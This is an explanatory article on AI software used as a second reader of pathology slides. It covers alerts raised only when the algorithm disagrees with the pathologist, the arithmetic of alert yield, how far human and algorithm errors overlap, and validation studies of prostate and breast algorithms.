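# AI as a second reader in pathology: showing the algorithm's result only when it disagrees with the pathologist

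## How a second read works and why the algorithm's result is held back

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue samples, and for most cancers their report settles whether the patient has the disease. They work by eye, through a microscope or on a screen, and sometimes miss something. A second read is a software check on that work. The pathologist examines the slides and records a diagnosis, an algorithm analyses images of the same slides, and the software compares the two results. In the strictest design, the pathologist learns of the algorithm's result only if it conflicts with the diagnosis, in which case a discordance alert prompts another look.

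An algorithm can often finish its analysis before the pathologist starts reading the slides, and some laboratories do show its result first. Others hold it back because they worry that seeing it early might influence the pathologist's reading.

### One biopsy, from needle to report

When a man has a prostate biopsy after a suspicious blood test, a urologist uses a needle to take several thin cores of tissue. Laboratory staff fix the cores in formalin, embed them in paraffin wax, cut very thin sections, mount these on glass and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The pathologist then searches the slides for adenocarcinoma, cancer of gland-forming cells. In *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025), Vidarshi Muthukumarana, a pathologist at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, says that a two-part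 prostate biopsy there comes to 36 slides. The cancer may occupy a few glands on one of them.

A pathologist who finds prostate cancer also grades how aggressive it looks, using the Grade Group, a five-step scale derived from the older Gleason score. If some glands look wrong but there are too few to be sure, the pathologist can report atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), which means suspicious but short of a cancer diagnosis, or order immunohistochemistry, extra staining that uses antibodies to detect particular proteins. For example, benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells that cancerous glands lack, and an antibody stain can show whether that layer is there. If nothing looks wrong, the diagnosis is benign. The pathologist then authorises the report, a step called sign-out.

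Other organs have more steps between benign and malignant. In the stomach and bowel, dysplasia is abnormal growth that may precede cancer. In the breast, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of cancerous cells still confined to a milk duct, while invasive carcinoma has spread into the surrounding tissue. A pathologist can miss or misclassify any of these lesions.

A mistaken "benign" diagnosis is hard to discover afterwards. *Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation of gastrointestinal endoscopic biopsies* (Ko, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that doctors treat the pathology result as confirmation, so a missed lesion goes unrecognised until the patient's next test. It describes such false negatives as the most common error in pathological diagnosis. Estimates of pathologists' overall error rate range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the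 type of case and the method of review, according to the College of American Pathologists' guideline on reviewing cases, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026).

### The safeguards laboratories already have

One long-standing safeguard is to reread a few cases at random. At the Seegene Medical Foundation in Seoul, where Ko works, pathologists reread about 12 of each colleague's stomach and bowel biopsies a month without seeing the original diagnosis, as the Korean Society of Pathologists recommends. This gives a rough idea of how often someone errs but does little for the individual patient. If a pathologist signs out 1,000 biopsies a month, for example, rereading 12 of them will catch on average 1.2% of the misses. Ko and colleagues also report that most discrepancies came to light one or two months after the diagnosis, often too late to matter clinically.

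Laboratories also ask a second pathologist to confirm certain diagnoses, above all cancer. When Maccabi Healthcare Services, a large Israeli health provider, began using second-read software for prostate biopsies in 2018, a second pathologist was already independently reviewing every cancer diagnosis. Only one pathologist read the roughly 60% of biopsies that were reported as benign. This arrangement makes sense as protection against needless surgery or radiotherapy, but it cannot find missed cancers, because those biopsies are reported as benign and don't get a second review.

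Two pathologists could read every case, but Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026), in the methods supplement to the American guideline, list the burdens of human case review as extra workload, slower reports, added cost and possible friction between colleagues. Software can check the cases reported as benign with less of this burden, by analysing them all and passing on only the slides that look wrong. Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, argue that reviewing the slides most likely to have been misdiagnosed is more productive than reviewing the same share at random. This is true as long as the algorithm gives high scores to the slides that pathologists misdiagnosed.

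### From scan to alert

For the software's read, a scanner first turns each glass slide into a whole-slide image, which can contain billions of pixels. A neural network can't process that many at once, so the software cuts the image into patches. Ko and colleagues chose patches of 256 by 256 pixels after trying sizes from 128 to 1,024. Larger patches were sometimes slightly more accurate but too coarse to show a pathologist where the lesion was, and the smallest made classification noticeably worse.

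Their first network scores each patch for three classes: malignant, dysplasia, and negative for dysplasia. The software puts the scores back in the patches' original positions to make a condensed map of the slide, and a second network uses that map to classify the whole slide. The patch scores are also laid over the image as colours, forming a heatmap that directs the pathologist to the suspicious area.

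The clearest public description of the remaining steps is for Galen Second Read, a prostate system from the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared it in January 2025. The software first measures how much tissue the image contains and how much of it is out of focus. It outputs a score for the likelihood of adenocarcinoma only if both figures fall within preset ranges. A slide that fails this check raises no alert because it has no score, not because it scored low. The software then compares the score with an alert threshold fixed in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the software flags the slide and provides the score and a heatmap; if it is below, the software outputs nothing further.

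Comparing the result with the pathologist's diagnosis is simple in this system because it takes only cases the pathologist has already called benign, so every flag is a disagreement. A system that covers several diagnoses first has to translate the report into the algorithm's categories. The Korean software does this by searching the text for keywords such as "carcinoma" or "adenoma". But pathologists often hedge, and the keyword rules count a phrase like "atypical glandular proliferation of undetermined significance" as dysplasia, while the algorithm may put the same slide in any of its three classes. Some alerts will therefore reflect an awkward translation more than a missed lesion.

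Suppose the pathologist missed a small cancer in the man's prostate biopsy and recorded a benign diagnosis, and one slide then scores above the threshold. The pathologist opens the flagged slide and sees the heatmap, which can be switched off to show the tissue unobstructed. The FDA summary lists three ways to resolve the alert. The pathologist may accept it and change the diagnosis to malignant, reject it and do nothing more, or decide the case needs more information, such as immunohistochemistry or a colleague's opinion. The share of alerts that lead to a changed diagnosis is called the alert yield.

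If every slide had scored below the threshold, the biopsy would not have been flagged and nobody would have looked at it again. A discordance alert cannot catch a cancer that both the pathologist and the algorithm overlook (a joint miss).

### Measuring the algorithm

Whether an alert deserves attention depends on how often the algorithm is right, and there are several ways to count that. Sandbank and colleagues tested a breast algorithm on 436 biopsies, 156 of them with invasive cancer. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

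| | Invasive cancer | No invasive cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm positive | 149 | 18 |
| Algorithm negative | 7 | 262 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the algorithm detects, here 149 of 156, or 95.5%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it correctly calls negative, here 262 of 280, or 93.6%. The 7 cancers it missed are false negatives, and the 18 disease-free cases it called positive are false positives. Predictive values are the shares of the algorithm's positive and negative results that are correct. Of the 167 biopsies it called positive, 149 had invasive cancer, a positive predictive value of 89.2%. Of the 269 it called negative, 262 had no invasive cancer, a negative predictive value of 97.4%.

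The same algorithm's predictive values change with how common the disease is. In the same paper, on a test set where 103 of 248 cases had DCIS, the algorithm reached 93.2% sensitivity and 93.8% specificity, and 91.4% of its positive calls were right. On a set closer to everyday practice, where 27 of 908 cases had DCIS, sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity to 98.6%, but only 69.3% of its positive calls were right. There were so many more benign cases that even a small rate of false alarms made up a large share of the positive calls. This matters a great deal for second reads, because missed cancers are rarer still among cases that a pathologist has called benign.

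The laboratory or the manufacturer can change the alert threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so one pair of sensitivity and specificity figures describes an algorithm at only one threshold. Studies therefore also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which covers all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The breast algorithm's AUC for invasive cancer was 0.99.

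All these figures need a reference standard, the diagnosis that a study treats as correct, and in pathology it usually comes from other pathologists. The two study pathologists in the breast validation agreed on 378 of the 436 cases. The other 58 went to a third specialist, and six of those still needed a joint session at a shared microscope. When Sandbank and colleagues measured the system in routine use, they used the signed-out reports as the reference standard. This is practical, but it makes the software look more accurate than it is, because anything that both the pathologist and the software miss counts as a correct negative.

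### Where systems differ

Second-read systems follow the same basic sequence but differ in several ways, including whether the check comes before or after sign-out. The Korean laboratory scans slides after sign-out, and pathologists look at the disagreements a few hours later or the next day. The American guideline favours a second review before the diagnosis is final, because a wrong report can lead to the wrong treatment, spread through the medical record, or reach a doctor who has since handed the patient on. American patients also often see their results before their doctor does. But waiting for a scan and an algorithm delays reports, most of which were right to begin with. The FDA's wording for Galen, cases "initially diagnosed as benign", fits either arrangement.

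Systems also differ in which disagreements trigger an alert. Galen looks only for missed cancer. The breast system at Maccabi raises an alert for invasive cancer in a case diagnosed as benign or in situ, and another for in situ disease in a case diagnosed as benign. The Korean system marks any mismatch, including cases where the pathologist's diagnosis is more serious than the algorithm's. Alerts in both directions can expose overdiagnosis as well as misses, but they also create more cases to review. They are less useful in a laboratory where a second pathologist already confirms every cancer.

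The pathologist who made the diagnosis can answer the alert quickly and already knows the case, but may be inclined to defend their first opinion. The College of American Pathologists describes the ideal reviewer as independent, with at least equal expertise, and working in a "psychologically safe environment". The FDA summary for Galen is ambiguous about who should review the slide. It describes "the pathologist" re-examining the slide and modifying the initial diagnosis, but elsewhere calls the flags a recommendation for "a second pathologist review".

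The largest difference between discordance alerts and a staged read is what the pathologist sees when the algorithm agrees. Discordance alerts show nothing, while in a staged read the pathologist records a diagnosis and then sees the algorithm's result for every case. Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, uses a staged read. According to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the regulator's decision summary, the pathologist must review the whole slide image and reach a diagnosis before activating the software. If the slide scores as suspicious, the software marks the single most suspicious point. If not, the viewer displays "Not Suspicious for Cancer". This message can itself influence the diagnosis, because a pathologist who had put off a decision on a doubtful slide might take it as permission to call the slide benign. A system limited to discordance alerts shows no such message.

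In a concurrent read, the pathologist can see the algorithm's result from the start. Vendors often call this a "first read", but the labels are used inconsistently. The chair of pathology at Galveston told Albert that the Ibex software there was a "second look" quality assurance tool, yet it runs overnight and sorts the slides by likelihood of cancer before the pathologists arrive. They still review every slide and can overrule the software, so it doesn't replace them. But a pathologist who already knows which slides scored high is no longer making an independent first judgement.

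### The case for holding the result back

The main reason to hold back the algorithm's result is to keep the two reads independent. Two readers who judge separately can catch each other's mistakes, but their agreement is worth less once one has seen the other's answer. Ko and colleagues feared that pathologists who saw the algorithm's predictions first would lean towards them, and would depend on them more as the algorithm improved. In their worst case, a pathologist trusts a negative prediction and signs out the case without checking the image. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. The Pathologist, a professional magazine, describes two forms: errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where a clinician acts on wrong advice without checking it.

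Holding the result back protects the first judgement from both kinds of error, but it doesn't protect later judgements. The magazine cites a figure of 7% for cases in which wrong AI advice overturned an evaluation that people had first got right on their own. A pathologist who answers a false alert could make the same mistake. Errors of omission can also still occur. A pathologist who knows that software will check every benign case may search the slides a little less hard, and if no alert has arrived by the next day, they can infer that the algorithm agreed.

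Pathologists are legally responsible for the diagnosis, and Ko and colleagues expected disputes if trusting the software led to a misdiagnosis. Recording the diagnosis before the algorithm's result is shown makes it clear what the pathologist concluded first and whether that changed later. For research, a laboratory can also count how many diagnoses changed after an alert. It can't do this when the result is visible from the start, because nobody knows what the pathologist would have diagnosed without it.

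The Seoul laboratory may have chosen a second read mainly because it could keep working as before. Its pathologists read biopsies under the microscope as soon as the slides are ready. Showing them the algorithm's result first would mean scanning every slide before they could start. It would probably also mean diagnosing from the scans, which makes *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, harder to spot and requires images at 40-times magnification or more. For a check afterwards, 20-times is enough, and the files are cheaper to store. The laboratory also has to rescan 2.4% of its slides, and in a second read a bad scan delays the check but not the diagnosis.

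### The case against

A second read gives the pathologist no help with the first, so every slide takes as long as before and the alerts add more work. If the algorithm can find a few malignant glands among 36 slides, it seems perverse to withhold that result until the pathologist has finished searching. Withholding it can also delay the work by a day. In Galveston, pathologists must order immunohistochemistry by late morning, and overnight sorting lets them find the doubtful slides in time. If an alert comes the next day, any stain the pathologist then orders starts later, and the patient may already have the report.

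It is not clear how much time an early result would save. Muthukumarana estimated that the software had halved the time she spent on triage, the quick morning pass to decide which cases come first and which need stains. Her time on diagnosis had not changed, because she still had to look at every slide. This is one pathologist's estimate, but it suggests that a laboratory giving up the early result loses faster sorting and earlier stains, and perhaps not much else. To save more time, pathologists would have to spend less of it on the slides with low scores, which is the behaviour that worries the people who hold the result back.

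### What professional bodies advise

Current guidance includes little on the order in which the pathologist and the algorithm should read a case. The College of American Pathologists' panel for its 2026 guideline set out to ask whether artificial intelligence reduces diagnostic error and searched the literature up to October 2024, but none of its six final statements mentions AI. Under those statements, laboratories should document their review procedures, carry out reviews promptly and monitor the results. The panel preferred independent review before the diagnosis is final, which fits a second read reasonably well, but it was writing about review in general.

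The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, by Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, advises laboratories to use each algorithm according to its intended use. It warns that clinicians might come to rely on a "second read" algorithm so heavily that it becomes the primary read in practice. None of its 15 recommendations specifies when the algorithm's result should appear, so the order depends on each product's label. The labels for Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read put the pathologist's diagnosis first.

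Albert reported that the College's AI committee planned to submit an implementation guide for publication during 2026. In February, the College told a US House subcommittee that "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses", as quoted in CAP Today's *Pathology and AI* (2026). In Britain, the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) opened a consultation in March on how its members use digital pathology and AI, to inform an update of its February 2023 position statement.

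## What the design assumes about when the algorithm is right

A second read corrects a missed cancer only when the algorithm is right about a case that the pathologist got wrong. A laboratory can't work out how often that will happen from the algorithm's overall accuracy, because the pathologist and the algorithm may tend to get the same cases wrong.

### Four outcomes

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a test for hospitals to run before they adopt a diagnostic AI. Clinicians record their diagnoses unaided, the AI analyses the same cases, and evaluators mark both against a reference standard. They have language models in mind, but the method works just as well for a pathologist and an image classifier. If the only question is whether cancer is present, there are four outcomes:

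| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist right | No alert | False alert |
| Pathologist wrong | Correct alert | No alert (joint miss) |

The software raises no alert when the pathologist and the algorithm are both right or both wrong, and the laboratory can't tell which has happened. A system with more than two categories can occasionally raise an alert when both are wrong, for example if the pathologist diagnoses benign tissue, the algorithm classifies it as dysplasia and the correct diagnosis is cancer.

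### The arithmetic of alerts

Take a system that checks only benign diagnoses. Let m be the share of those diagnoses in which the pathologist missed a cancer, s the algorithm's sensitivity on those missed cancers, f the share of truly benign cases that it flags, and r the chance that the pathologist accepts a correct alert. Let w be the chance that the pathologist accepts a false one. Then, as shares of all the cases called benign:

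- correct alerts are ms and false alerts are (1 − m)f
- the misses that remain are m(1 − s) + ms(1 − r), that is, the joint misses plus the correct alerts that the pathologist rejects
- wrong revisions are (1 − m)fw

The alert yield is then (msr + (1 − m)fw) / (ms + (1 − m)f).

Suppose a laboratory has called 1,000 cases benign, with m at 3%, s at 90% and f at 10%. The pathologists have missed 30 cancers. The algorithm flags 27 of them, along with 97 of the 970 truly benign cases. The other 3 cancers are joint misses. The table shows the results for lower values of s or r, assuming that nobody accepts a false alert.

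| s | r | Alerts | Cancers corrected | Joint misses | Correct alerts rejected | Misses left | Alert yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 124 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 22% |
| 90% | 80% | 124 | 21.6 | 3 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 17% |
| 50% | 100% | 112 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 13% |
| 50% | 80% | 112 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 18 | 11% |

When s is high, most of the remaining misses come from pathologists rejecting correct alerts, so reviewing alerts more carefully would help. When s is 50%, 15 cancers trigger no alert, and more careful review of alerts can't catch them.

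If pathologists accept some false alerts, the yield rises. The Pathologist cites a 7% rate at which wrong AI advice overturns a correct judgement. At that rate, the 97 false alerts would produce about 7 wrong revisions and raise the yield in the first row from 22% to 27%. An extra stain would probably catch many of these wrong revisions before they reached the patient, but a laboratory that reports a high yield still needs to show that the changes were correct.

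A laboratory also can't calculate s from its alert records. Two laboratories could have almost identical logs, each with 15 correct alerts per 1,000 cases. If the first had 30 missed cancers, its s would be 50% and 15 cancers would remain undetected. If the second had about 17, its s would be 90% and fewer than 2 would remain undetected.

The 3% in the example is a plausible value for prostate biopsies. In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021) cite estimates of 1% to 4% for the false-negative rate. They ran Paige Prostate on biopsies from 100 patients in Brazil, and it led them to cancer or a suspicious lesion in 11 biopsy regions that two experienced pathologists had agreed were benign. That is about 2.7% of the regions the two had called benign, not counting any lesions the software also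 missed.

### Why published sensitivity can mislead

A published sensitivity covers all the cancers in a test set, most of which pathologists would have found without help. The benefit of the second read depends on s, the share of the cancers they would have missed that the algorithm detects. Suppose the laboratory in the example had also diagnosed 570 cancers correctly, making 600 in total. An algorithm that detected 564 of those 570 but only 15 of the 30 missed ones would have an overall sensitivity of 96.5%, even though s was 50%.

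The two figures would match if the errors were independent, meaning that the algorithm was no more likely to miss a cancer the pathologist missed than one the pathologist found. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which the errors aren't independent. In 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model is wrong in 6%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. Independent readers with the same overall error rates would both be wrong in only 0.71%. The model is right in 92.5% of all cases, but in only 84% of those the clinician got wrong.

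Validation studies rarely contain enough cancers missed by pathologists to estimate s, the share of those cancers that the algorithm catches. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a prostate algorithm detected all 109 malignant slides, while the consensus of 11 pathologists missed two. Only those two slides bear on s, and catching both is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 16%. Two specialists set the reference standard, so any cancer that both they and the algorithm overlooked would not count as a miss.

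Some studies use the algorithm's result to help set the reference standard. da Silva and colleagues accepted a diagnosis as true whenever Paige Prostate and the two pathologists agreed, and ordered new sections and stains only when they didn't. Under that rule the software was bound to catch every recorded miss, because a cancer that the software and both pathologists overlooked was recorded as benign. They also stained 113 randomly chosen slides on which everyone agreed, and confirmed every diagnosis. This is mildly reassuring, but finding no errors in 113 slides is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, which is higher than the 1.7% of unflagged cases that are hidden cancers in the worked example with s at 50%.

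In *Development and external validation of a transfer learning-based system*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule for bowel cancer. They divided each slide into small squares, accepted a square's label when two pathologists and the AI agreed on it, and sent the other squares to a chief pathologist. The AI then detected 163 of the 164 malignant slides.

Ko and colleagues reasoned that a case which both the pathologist and the AI called negative seemed to need no further check, because their software had a negative predictive value of 97.2%. But this value has the same weakness. They measured it against the pathologists' own diagnoses, so it can't show that the pathologist and the AI rarely miss the same case.

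### How much the errors overlap

In a 1986 software engineering experiment that Amoei and colleagues describe, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already argued that even very different designs fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

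Pathology has hard inputs too. One of the two cancerous regions that Paige Prostate missed in Brazil was atrophic, so it resembled shrunken benign glands. Atrophy was also the most common cause of the software's false alarms, causing 14 of 27. Training may make the software's errors overlap more with pathologists' errors. Paige Prostate was trained on diagnoses, without outlines of the cancer, so if pathologists had regularly called some kind of cancer benign, it would have learned to do the same.

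A bad slide or image can also mislead both readers. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) tested several neural networks on magnified photographs of skin lesions. The networks failed on the same images more often than chance would explain, and human accuracy fell sharply on those images. The team identified poor image quality as a main cause. For prostate biopsies, *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* found no obvious similarity in appearance among the tumours the algorithm missed. The only noticeable factor was that some of the slides were poorly cut, poorly stained or physically damaged.

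But pathologists also miss cancers that are easy to recognise. In Seoul, one overlooked a cancerous piece of tissue that lay outside the microscope's field of view. An algorithm that analyses the whole slide is not especially likely to miss it. So s depends on what share of a laboratory's misses are lapses rather than hard cases. A second read should help most where tired or hurried pathologists overlook obvious cancers, and least where specialists miss only subtle ones.

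The largest relevant dataset comes from mammography, where cancers that readers miss are often found later. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) used about a million Norwegian examinations to compare cancers found at screening with interval cancers, most of them diagnosed within two years of a negative result. When set to flag 10% of examinations, the system flagged 92.8% of the screen-detected cancers but only 38.2% of the interval cancers. When set to flag 3%, it flagged 81.5% and 19.0%.

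An s of 38% in the worked example would leave 18 or 19 of the 30 cancers hidden. This is probably too pessimistic for pathology, because a cancer that a pathologist misses is by definition on the slide, while some interval cancers were not yet visible, or not yet present, at screening.

In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) dealt with that problem by asking experts to review earlier mammograms from 729 Australian cancer cases. The experts identified cancers that had been visible on mammograms two radiologists had read as normal. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, against 90% and 87% of the other cancers. The gap is much smaller than in Norway, though it isn't clear whether the models analysed the mammogram on which the radiologists missed the cancer or a later, easier one. Adapting the better model to Australian images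 made a larger difference than this gap, raising its detection of the missed cancers from about 68% to 83%.

Other evidence suggests that human and AI errors overlap only partly. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) compared human and AI reports on chest X-rays. When at least one report contained an error, the other was error-free in 73% of cases in one dataset and 79% in another. In pathology, *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) cites a result by Wang and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that had spread. Combining AI with a pathologist's diagnoses cut the human error rate by about 85%, so the AI and the pathologist can hardly have shared many errors in that test.

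None of this gives a laboratory its own value of s, which would take a lot of work to measure. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent readers. At the error rates in their example, an audit of 1,000 cases is so imprecise that it would clear a truly independent pair only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases would do so only 60% of the time. A laboratory could learn something from a smaller check, such as sending a random sample of unflagged benign cases to a specialist, but finding a few joint misses would still require rereading many slides.

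### Counting slides or counting cases

Even a low false-alert rate per slide can produce many false alerts per case, because a prostate biopsy may have 12 slides or more and one flagged slide is enough to send the whole case back. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of slides, and the slides were independent, it would flag 46% of benign 12-slide cases (1 − 0.95^12). To keep the false-alert rate at 10% of cases, as in the worked example, it could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of slides.

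Slides from the same patient aren't independent, so false alarms affect somewhat fewer patients than they otherwise would. In Brazil, Paige Prostate wrongly flagged 7% of benign biopsy regions and 22% of cancer-free patients, most of whom had six regions each. If the regions had been independent, about 35% of those patients would have been flagged. The false alarms must have clustered in certain patients, presumably those with a lot of benign tissue that resembles cancer. Breast biopsies at Maccabi had only about two slides per case, so the per-slide and per-case rates were closer. Sandbank and colleagues report invasive-cancer alerts on 4.2% of slides, which came from about 6% of the benign cases.

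Some alerts concern patients whose cancer the pathologist has already found. In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, the algorithm would have flagged 34 slides from 28 patients if the laboratory had used it as a second read. Of those patients, 23 had cancer in another core. An alert on one of their slides might change the estimated extent of the disease, but not the diagnosis of cancer.

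Counting by case makes sensitivity look better too, because the algorithm needs to detect only one of a patient's cancerous slides. Paige Prostate missed two cancerous regions in Brazil, but it flagged at least one other region from each of those patients, so its sensitivity per patient was 100%. Having several regions to detect helps less when a pathologist has missed the cancer altogether, since there may be only one small focus to find. In three of the four patients whose diagnoses the software would have changed, the flagged region was the only abnormal one.

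### What pathologists have to do

The formulas use fixed values for m, r and w, but all three depend on how pathologists behave once they know the software is there. The design assumes that they read as carefully as they would without it, that they don't take the absence of an alert as confirmation, and that they judge each alert on its merits.

The formulas do show how much more careless pathologists could become before the second read stopped helping. The misses left at the end are m(1 − sr), so if m starts at 3%, patients are no better off than without the software once m reaches 3% divided by (1 − sr). That threshold is almost 11% if s is 90% and r is 80%, but only 5% if s is 50% and r is unchanged. The real margin may be wider, because cancers that pathologists overlook through inattention are likely to be easier for the algorithm to detect.

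Evidence from sport shows that later review can change a first judgement. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), tennis umpires called close balls "in" at an adjusted rate of 42.8% without the Hawk-Eye review system and 49.0% with it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) describes similar tennis research that found fewer errors overall on close calls and attributed the shift to the psychological burden of being overruled. It also cites some evidence that monitoring reduced shirking among baseball umpires.

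Review might make pathologists more careful in general, or more careful about only one kind of error. If the software checks only benign diagnoses, a pathologist can avoid being overruled by calling more doubtful cases suspicious or ordering more stains. That would reduce missed cancers, but the extra work wouldn't appear in the alert count.

A pathologist can reasonably take some reassurance from the absence of a flag. In the worked example, the chance that an unflagged case contains a missed cancer falls from 3% to 0.3% if s is 90%, but only to 1.7% if s is 50%. In the latter case, a pathologist who relies on the published sensitivity will feel safer than they should.

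Judging each alert on its merits is hard when most are false. The worked example has between three and four false alerts for each correct one, so a pathologist may get used to dismissing them. One who trusts the software too much will accept more alerts, both correct and false. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, which also avoids asking pathologists to review their own mistakes. That clinician would need to judge the slide before learning which finding came from the pathologist and which from the algorithm.

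### Does silence discard useful information?

When the pathologist and the algorithm both call a case benign, a system that shows only disagreements hides whether the algorithm's score was just below the threshold. If the algorithm's confidence tends to be low on cases that people also get wrong, showing those scores could help catch some of the cases that both miss. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), in which people judged 15 cases as cancer or benign with and without an AI's help, includes one case that fits this pattern. The AI's confidence was lowest, at 64%, on the only case that both it and most of the participants got wrong.

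In that case, however, people were right 12% of the time on their own and 4% of the time when they saw the AI's output. In the two other cases that the AI got wrong, its confidence was 94% and 82%, and seeing its output reduced people's accuracy from 86% to 46% and from 74% to 32%. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but these results give little reason to think that pathologists would make good use of a doubtful score. A laboratory that wants another look at doubtful cases can lower the alert threshold instead of showing the score for every case.

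There is also a theoretical argument for withholding agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they already know, so they count the shared evidence twice and become too confident. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, they do better without its opinion, and only a sufficiently capable AI makes up for the double counting.

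Experiments on selective advice mostly favour it, though few of them resemble pathology. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) compared a system that could withhold recommendations with a version that always gave one. The selective system did better, especially when contradictory advice took more effort to resolve. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) derives a rule for revealing information when the expected reduction in the person's errors exceeds a threshold. On benchmark data, this rule did better than showing everything or showing nothing. In the paper's user studies, the advantage varied between tasks, perhaps because people are less likely to follow advice they didn't request. If so, r would be lower for a second read.

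*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports the closest parallel, an experiment in which 1,096 online workers estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release. Everyone made an unaided estimate first. One group then always saw the algorithm's estimate, as in a staged read. Another group saw it only when a second model predicted that it would be more accurate than their own, which happened 37% of the time. This selective group made better final estimates than the first, scoring 0.781 against 0.770 on the main measure, where 1 is perfect. People who got no advice scored 0.719.

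Participants in the selective group adopted the algorithm's exact estimate in 73.5% of the cases where they saw it and it differed from theirs, compared with 30.5% in the group that always saw it. But a group that got advice at random times also adopted it 68.3% of the time, so people seem to respond to rare advice whether or not it is well chosen. For a second read, this suggests that rare alerts would raise both r and w.

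Constant advice also changed the participants' first estimates. People who got no advice put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were unusually accurate. The algorithm never gave zero, and people who always saw its answers almost stopped giving it too. The selective group still gave zero in 11.0% of its estimates. If pathologists also began to imitate an algorithm they saw on every case, their errors would overlap more with the algorithm's, and s would fall.

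Noti and Chen's rule showed advice when the algorithm was probably right, whereas a discordance alert appears whenever the algorithm and the pathologist disagree. In the worked example, the algorithm is wrong in 78% of those cases, so a rule designed only to maximise accuracy would suppress most of the alerts. Laboratories accept the false alerts because missing a cancer is much worse than looking at a slide again. Noti and Chen's experiment shows how ignoring that difference can lead to more of the serious errors. The group that saw advice selectively wrongly rated 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low-risk, compared with 42% in the group that always saw advice and 36% in the group that saw none.

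Showing no alert is harder to defend when a slide is too blurred to score, because the pathologist may assume that the software found nothing. A notice that the slide couldn't be scored wouldn't include a result from the algorithm, so it couldn't bias the diagnosis. It would also draw attention to the poor-quality slides on which people and algorithms are both more likely to be wrong.

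## Tests on archived slides and the evidence given to the US regulator

Pathology laboratories keep their slides for years, so the cheapest way to test an algorithm as a second reader is on biopsies that pathologists have already diagnosed. Researchers scan the old slides, run the algorithm and compare its results with the original reports. Specialists then re-examine the disagreements, sometimes with new sections and stains, and count how many slides originally called benign contain cancer.

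That count is the number of errors the software could have caught. It doesn't show how many a working pathologist would have corrected, because nobody had to decide whether to believe an alert while a patient waited for the report. The original pathologists also didn't know that software would check them, so the test can't show whether knowing would have changed how they read. For the earlier formulas, archived slides give a good estimate of f, the false-alert rate, and a rough estimate of m and s. To estimate r and w, the chances that a pathologist accepts a correct or a false alert, from these slides, researchers have to ask pathologists to read them again.

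### Second reading and pre-screening at Yale

*An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (2021) reports a test of Paige Prostate on 1,876 cores from 118 consecutive patients at Yale. Paige employees co-wrote the paper, but none of the training slides came from Yale, and the team did not adjust the software for Yale's slides. The software disagreed with the signed-out diagnosis on 80 cores.

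The team considered using the software for second reads and for pre-screening. A second read would have raised alerts on 34 cores that the software found suspicious and the pathologist had reported as free of cancer and atypia. In pre-screening, the software reads first and pathologists look only at what it flags. The risk in that use comes from the other 46 cores, where the software found nothing and the pathologist had reported cancer or atypia.

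Two specialists in urological pathology reviewed images of the 80 cores, mixed with 30 others, without knowing the earlier diagnosis or the software's result. They found no missed cancer among the 34 alerts. At least one specialist saw atypical glands in 16 of these cores, two contained no prostate tissue, and neither specialist saw anything atypical in the other 16. They then looked at those 16 again with the software's mark on the suspicious spot, and at least one specialist saw atypical glands in six. The mark may have drawn their attention to real lesions or swayed their judgment. Most of the suspicious spots were under 0.2 mm across, and the team did not settle the question with new stains.

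Missed cancers were hard to find at Yale because a trainee and a urological specialist read most prostate biopsies there, and doubtful ones went to a consensus conference. The pathologists had also examined three stained levels of each core, while the software analysed only one. But the second read would have created little work, since the software flagged 34 (2.5%) of the 1,387 cores without a diagnosis of cancer or atypia.

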